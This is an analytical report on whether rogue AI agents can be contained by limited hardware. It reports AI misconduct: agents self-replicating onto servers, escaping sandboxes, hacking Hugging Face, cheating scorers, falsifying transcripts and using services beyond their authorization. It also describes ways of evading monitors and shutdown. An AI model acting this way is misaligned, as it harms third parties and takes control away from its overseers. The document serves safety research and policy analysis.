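The agents need money for hardware. METR's example of a way to earn it is business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments. If rogue agents took 5% of the money stolen this way, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

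An AI agent can't legally own a company or sign a contract, but METR thought that basic identity checks at hardware sellers and cloud companies would not be hard to get around. Agents could also buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the world's inference capacity.

To avoid being shut down, the agents could spread over many small clusters instead of one large one. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these clusters hidden.

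At current prices, a B300 server rents for about $210,000 a year, so an income of $200 million, METR's figure, would pay for about 950 servers. Each server has eight chips, which in the tests described earlier ran either seven Kimi K3 coding sessions at full speed or 48 slow ones. At those rates, the money would support about 6,700 agents at full speed or 46,000 slow ones.

Several of METR's assumptions have changed since 2024, and not all in the same direction:

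- **Gaming cards matter less for the largest models.** An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 49 of them to hold Kimi K3's weights, with slow links between them. Their share of world capacity has probably fallen too, because data centers have grown so fast.
- **Small models can do more.** A model that fits on one or two chips can now do some of the work that needed a much larger model in 2024, which makes gaming cards useful again for agents that don't need the best model.
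- **Servers are harder to get.** Rental prices have risen, and the new American rule on remote access gives data centers a reason to check their large customers.
- **Fraud may pay less.** Human criminals can use the same models, so a 5% share of the market could be harder to win.

### Byrnes's case that future AI will need far less

All these figures assume that capable AI will keep needing as much memory as it does now. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagrees. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed. "Human-level" here means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate allows researchers about three years to make such a system efficient after they learn how to build it.

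The argument uses the human brain as an upper limit:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and Byrnes estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross them each second.
2. If a computer needs at most one arithmetic operation to do the work of one signal, 10¹⁴ operations per second are enough. The RTX 4090 can do about 8 × 10¹³.
3. By comparing part of the brain with language models that hold similar knowledge, Byrnes estimates that an adult has stored at most about 10 GB of learned information. The card reads its memory at 1,000 GB per second, so it could go through all of that 100 times a second.

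The memory estimate is the weakest step. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 GB, after considering people who seem to have memorized thousands of books, but kept the 75% figure. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so a system that needed 100 GB would have to keep most of its data in slower memory. If each synapse counted as one parameter, the brain would take about 53 TB at 4.25 bits each, which is 34 times as much as Kimi K3's weights and would fill three GB300 racks. Byrnes lists this among the ways the estimate could be badly wrong, along with the possibility that researchers may miss whatever makes the brain efficient and rely on scale instead.

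Byrnes is describing a kind of AI that nobody has built and expects it to need important new ideas, so the estimate doesn't show how far today's models can shrink. But if the estimate is right, the argument from scarce hosting would fail completely, because a dangerous AI could run on hardware that hundreds of thousands of people already have at home.

One reply is that whoever controls the large data centers would still have much more capable AI. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough protection, because a human-level system on a gaming PC might be able to design a pandemic regardless of what larger systems could do, and the owners of those larger systems might not use them to make the world safer against one.

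There is also a less speculative reason to expect the memory requirement to fall. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability drops by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates don't cover memory, but a model that takes less computation to train is often smaller and so needs less memory to run.

### RepliBench

Apart from needing suitable hardware, an AI that tried to spread would have to obtain its weights, find money or servers, install itself and stay installed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests these abilities separately in *RepliBench*, published in April 2025. *RepliBench* has 20 groups of tasks, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies.

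The best of the seven models tested had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will meet it if the tries are independent. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the same model met the standard on nine of the 20 groups.

The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but all of them failed the simulated identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past more realistic protections around a model's weights. AISI expected models to improve quickly at the identity check, because better image generators came out soon after the test.

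AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The 2025 models were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an AI has to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. As of late October 2026, AISI had listed no newer RepliBench results on its blog, so the latest figures are for models that are more than a year old and several generations behind.

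RepliBench is better at ruling out replication than at predicting it. A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but one that can do each step separately may still fail to do them all in sequence.

### Palisade's tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, gave each AI agent a single instruction to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. The servers ran simple web applications, and the researchers had built one weakness into each application. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

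The open-weight models copied themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model | Hardware for one copy | Success rate, without refusals | Success rate, with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 13% | 13% |
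| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two H100s, for the Qwen copy | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Two H100s, for the Qwen copy | 33% | 15% |

Progress was fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6% of the time, and GPT-5 never succeeded. Among the open models, Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as the older Qwen model, which is more than four times its size.

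Some copies also made further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the servers at each stage had different weaknesses.

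Air and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were much easier than a real attack. The servers had no defenses, the instruction named the target, and each target already had suitable GPUs. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about an AI escaping on its own.

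In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as saying that the world is close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. That claim goes further than the experiment did. The largest model tested has a 119 GB file, about a thirteenth the size of Kimi K3's. Thousands of computers could hold a model of that size, but far fewer could hold a frontier model. Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialized systems and much more hardware.

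The tests also measured ability rather than inclination, since the agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. More recent evidence about other unsanctioned behavior is less reassuring. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supply chain without instruction or authorization during an incident at the institute.

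### Open-weight models need no escape

Anyone can download Kimi K3, so a person could start a rogue deployment without stealing the model, and its developer can't take back downloaded copies. Some of the Qwen models often refused Palisade's task, but Air and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can remove such refusals from an open-weight model.

An escaped closed model would therefore be most dangerous while it was ahead of the open ones. For cyberattacks, that lead is short. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed models at cyberattacks.

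### How much hardware a rogue population needs

The next table estimates the hardware rogue agents would need if they used Kimi K3 on B300 servers. The lower figures assume each server runs 48 agents at about 11 tokens per second each, and the higher figures assume it runs seven agents at 76 tokens per second each. Agents running on racks would need only about a quarter as many chips as in the higher figures, and agents that spend much of their time waiting would need even fewer.

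| | One instance | 1,000 busy agents | 1 million busy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1 | 21 to 143 | 21,000 to 143,000 |
| Power | 14.5 kW | 0.3 to 2.1 MW | 300 to 2,100 MW |
| Monthly rent | $17,500 | $0.4 to $2.5 million | $0.4 to $2.5 billion |

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, there are a million rogue AI agents by April 2027. That many agents would use between 2% and 13% of all the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. Its author thinks the size of the models would limit the population to a few million at most. The scenario also has about 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026, but there was no public sign of them that month.

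### Rented servers

An agent could rent one server if it could earn $17,500 a month and either pass an identity check or find a person to pass it. The cloud company could shut the server off in minutes, but only if it had a reason to suspect this customer.

Running a thousand agents would cost between $4 million and $30 million a year, well within METR's estimate of what they could earn. They could rent hardware from several cloud companies so that no single bill stood out. Whether scarce hosting would limit them in this case depends on how well those companies check their customers and share what they find.

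It also assumes that the owner of a server wants to stop a rogue agent, but the owner has a financial incentive to keep any customer that pays its bills. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a fictional case in which someone at a cloud company notices that an advanced AI is renting the company's servers, then copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. People at real cloud companies would also have an incentive to profit from a rogue agent rather than report it.

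The argument is much stronger for a million agents. Renting hardware for them would cost $4 billion to $30 billion a year, and even the lower figure is many times METR's estimate of their income. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for its capacity at SpaceXAI, so the agents would be among the largest customers in the industry. They could not rent that much capacity without the largest cloud companies learning a good deal about them.

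### Compromised servers

Agents that break into servers avoid paying rent, but a model of Kimi K3's size needs an unusual machine, with eight B300s or their equivalent. The agents would have to break into such a machine and move 1.56 TB onto it. The machine is probably already doing paid work, so if the agents took it over, the owner would soon see jobs failing or running slowly.

Small models can run on many more computers. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) built by researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions. The worm runs open-weight models on the GPUs of the machines it infects and uses the models to plan its next attack. Such a worm doesn't need a connection to a cloud company that could cut it off.

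Speed is one advantage for the attacker. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while the typical organization takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a security company cited by Air and colleagues. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* identifies a different bottleneck, the shortage of exceptionally powerful attacks that work on widely used software without users doing anything. GovAI estimates that if AI made these attacks available to many more people, worms that damage data could plausibly cause billions of dollars in additional losses each year.

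A thousand Kimi K3 agents would need to hold 21 to 143 suitable servers at once, whose owners could notice them. The agents would die out if they lost servers faster than they captured new ones, so a large population could survive only if defenders responded very slowly or the agents controlled one company's entire fleet. A million agents would need at least 21,000 servers. Only the largest operators have that many in one place, so the agents would have to take over a major data center from the inside.

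### A willing host

If the owner of the hardware wants the agents to run, the agents don't need to pay, prove an identity or hide from the owner. A single instance could run at any of the several thousand sites with suitable hardware, or on an enthusiast's cluster of desktop machines. The owner of a single server holds nearly all the evidence about it, and in this case would not want to share it.

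A thousand agents would need at most 2.1 megawatts on B300 servers, well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite images become reliable for detecting data centers. A company or criminal group that already owned about a thousand suitable chips could host them without renting any. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to use the cloud instead. This would keep more of the hardware where inspectors can watch it, but it wouldn't affect chips that small buyers already have.

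Only a government or one of the largest companies could host a million agents. With B300 servers, the site or sites would need 300 megawatts or more, and outsiders could probably find them. Horinger, the best-documented Chinese AI site, has about a fifth of the computing capacity that the lower estimate requires. Even after finding the agents, other governments would have to persuade or pressure the host to switch them off, or use force.

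## Rogue agents inside the data center, and shutting them down

A rogue agent that stays in its developer's data centers does not need to steal its weights, pay for chips or use a false identity, because the weights are already in memory, the developer has paid for the hardware, and many legitimate agents do similar work on the same machines.

A few unauthorized agents would barely change the total capacity in use. One instance of Kimi K3 would take about 0.002% of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and a thousand busy Kimi K3 agents would take between 0.02% and 0.15%. Agents that share an instance already in use may need no extra chips at all. The developer would know which buildings to search even if its hardware were less concentrated, but it would have difficulty telling one agent's work from another's.

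### METR's study of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment inside the companies that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

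The agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. A METR researcher wrote 16 good and 16 bad plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best models did little better than chance at telling the good plans from the bad ones.

**Motive.** Agents often cheated when tasks were very hard. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one difficult programming task. In another test, the account it was supposed to use had run out of credit, so it found and used a free AI service online. An agent might also take extra computing power to finish a task. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

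**Opportunity.** The same researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's planning notes, and an AI does much of its planning in writing that monitors can read. Rein estimated that a Claude model working against Anthropic would be caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take so many actions.

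METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. According to 80,000 Hours, such a deployment might have enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

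Taking the weights would have been harder than starting such a deployment. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule in May 2026, and Meta had none that was publicly known.

The companies had some influence over what METR published, since they could remove confidential details and leave the study without public notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but does not appear to have published one by early December. The existing findings therefore describe models the companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

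### The July 2026 incident

In July, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from other agents.

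Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in an internal system that supplied their software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

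Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though METR says those agents were often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the rogue agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, so the next table relies on OpenAI's account.

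| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The overloaded software system had failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed tests on July 7 |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
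| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and soon stopped the test |
| July 20 | Stolen passwords linked the two cases | Told Hugging Face and cut the test machines' network access |
| July 23 | | Reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked the weights |
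| July 29 | Staff found another saved version from the same family | Shut it down |

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI began responding a week later, after other agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.

Once responders started, they worked quickly. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster. This fits METR's earlier conclusion that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown. But 22 days had passed since the June 27 alert. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also describes that alert. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs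 could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, although nobody had approved what they did. They used computing power that OpenAI had given them, so a check for missing chips would not have detected them.

The incident prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April.

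### Leaving a sandbox without leaving the data center

Developers usually run a model on one set of servers and its agents' commands in a sandbox on separate computers. When an agent runs a program, the servers send the text of its command to the sandbox, which carries it out and sends back the result.

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox can send commands to more machines, but the model that makes its decisions still runs on the developer's chips. Even if the agent takes over a computer on another continent, the developer can stop it by switching off those chips or refusing its requests to the model. The developer loses that control if the agent copies the model's weights and finds other hardware to run them.

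The July agents left their sandboxes, but there is no public evidence that they took any weights. OpenAI's description of the break-in lists passwords, private code and data. The largest download it gives a size for was 731 MB, less than 1/2,000 of Kimi K3's weight file. A full audit of every outgoing transfer would be stronger evidence. METR also found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs its monitors read.

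OpenAI had to deal separately with the agents, the instances and the weight files. It ended the test, which stopped the agents. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference with the research model and models derived from it. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage and deleted the copies in their original locations. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. An extra version turned up on July 29, which shows how easily a company can overlook a copy on its own computers.

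### Switching off a data center

A large data center is physically easy to shut down once someone has decided to do it. The owner is known and can stop the machines remotely. The building also needs constant power and cooling. Cutting the grid connection alone may not be enough, because many sites have backup generators. If coolant stopped flowing through a GB300 rack at full power, 135 kilowatts of heat would build up in roughly 1.4 metric tons of equipment. Even if that heat spread evenly, the rack would warm by about a degree every five seconds, and the chips would heat up much faster.

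Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that unplugging one machine can't shut down a powerful AI system, because the system runs on many computers. Companies are therefore developing more selective controls. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one that can stop a single request, an agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials that agents need.

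The next table compares several ways to stop an AI, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| What is cut off | Who could do it | What else would stop |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's credentials | The company running the agent | Almost nothing |
| One model, everywhere | Its developer and every cloud company that hosts it | All customers' work with that model |
| One data center | Its owner | Every other service in the building |
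| Power to a region | Grid operators or a government | Homes, businesses and other data centers |
| The global internet | Many companies and governments together | Payments, communications and much else |

The narrow options depend on knowing which agent or model to stop. OpenAI now has an AI system that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For severe cases, OpenAI wants the shutdown to become fully automatic. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but that monitoring was built after the break-in, which gives it an advantage in detecting it.

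Automatic shutdown can stop a rogue agent only if monitoring detects it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, according to Axios. Across all ten runs, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time.

The broader options are costly because legitimate users share the hardware. Anthropic pays up to $41 million a day for the capacity it rents from SpaceXAI, and customers could lose far more if their own businesses depended on the model. A manager who shut down a large site over a false alarm would have to explain that loss, and could easily put off responding to an alarm that seemed minor. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let the agents continue even though stopping them would have disrupted only an internal test.

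Shutting down one site may leave the same model running at others, where its agents could resume their work. A complete shutdown requires a current list of every instance and weight file, and the cooperation of every owner.

American lawmakers have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that developers would have to report only certain serious events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The July agents were taking a structured test, so developers might not have to report a similar incident. Lawmakers have also proposed the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic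 risk.

A government would also need to know whose AI was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker became one of their main problems. In July, four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were involved.

### When the AI is already everywhere

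*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, considers a much worse case, in which the AI has already spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and threatens humanity or the American government. It examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

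1. **Nuclear explosions high above the Earth.** These create an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to a tenth, and large data centers may be well shielded. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

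2. **Shutting down the internet.** One target would be the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. American organizations run most of them, but stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder still, with more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables in use or planned.

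3. **Releasing other AI programs.** Some would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed, while others would find and delete it. Nobody has built such programs for this purpose, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and advance planning. Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. An instance on one server or rack would keep running, because its chips exchange data over their own links.

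The study deliberately leaves out local measures, so its pessimistic conclusions don't apply to them. If the AI's locations are known, Vermeer expects cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. The study's scenario also assumes an AI far harder to stop than anything METR found in early 2026. The study is relevant to the containment claim mainly because it shows the value of acting while an AI is still in a few known places.

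### Data centers as military targets

Some strategists want countries to use the vulnerability of data centers to deter one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each country would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centers.

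Deterrence of this kind requires rivals to know how far a project has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A breakthrough in the software inside a data center, for example, would not change the building's appearance. A country could therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project. Wildeford also doubts the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

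Destroyed capacity is also fairly quick to replace. At the past year's growth rate, new chips would make up for the loss of the five largest sites in about seven weeks, and for the loss of half the world's capacity in about five months. These estimates assume that chip factories survive and that there are enough buildings for the new chips. The damage would last much longer if an attack also hit the factories.

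Data centers have already become targets in war, for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third facility in Bahrain, according to the flyingpenguin blog post *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the centers supported American military and intelligence networks. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region went down together, so customers who relied on a second zone as a backup could lose both.

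*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers over more places to protect them from such attacks. This would make them harder to destroy, but anyone trying to stop a rogue AI would have more sites to find and switch off.

### A single point of capture

Concentration also gives whoever takes control of one company's systems an enormous amount of computing power. 80,000 Hours says this makes AI companies a very attractive target for a rogue AI. OpenAI alone was using almost 9% of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, which could be enough to run a million busy Kimi K3 agents.

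An AI that took over the software managing a cluster would control every machine in it, without having to break into each one separately. The July agents gained this kind of control over one research cluster, but not over the systems that serve OpenAI's customers, which the company says were unaffected. The number of buildings therefore matters less than how a company divides control within them. The company can, for example, give each cluster its own administrators and require two people to approve any access to the weights.

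People could seize control too. A few executives or administrators could misuse a company's models, and a government could take over a handful of sites more easily than thousands. The tools for stopping a rogue AI could make this easier. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid license. Such chips could cut off a rogue AI wherever it was running, but whoever issued the licenses could also shut down a competitor or a political opponent.

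Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that it is dangerous to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path for AI. He is not a neutral party, since Meta is one of the largest owners of AI chips. Spreading chips among more owners would make the chips harder to seize, but fully shutting down a model would then require more owners to agree.
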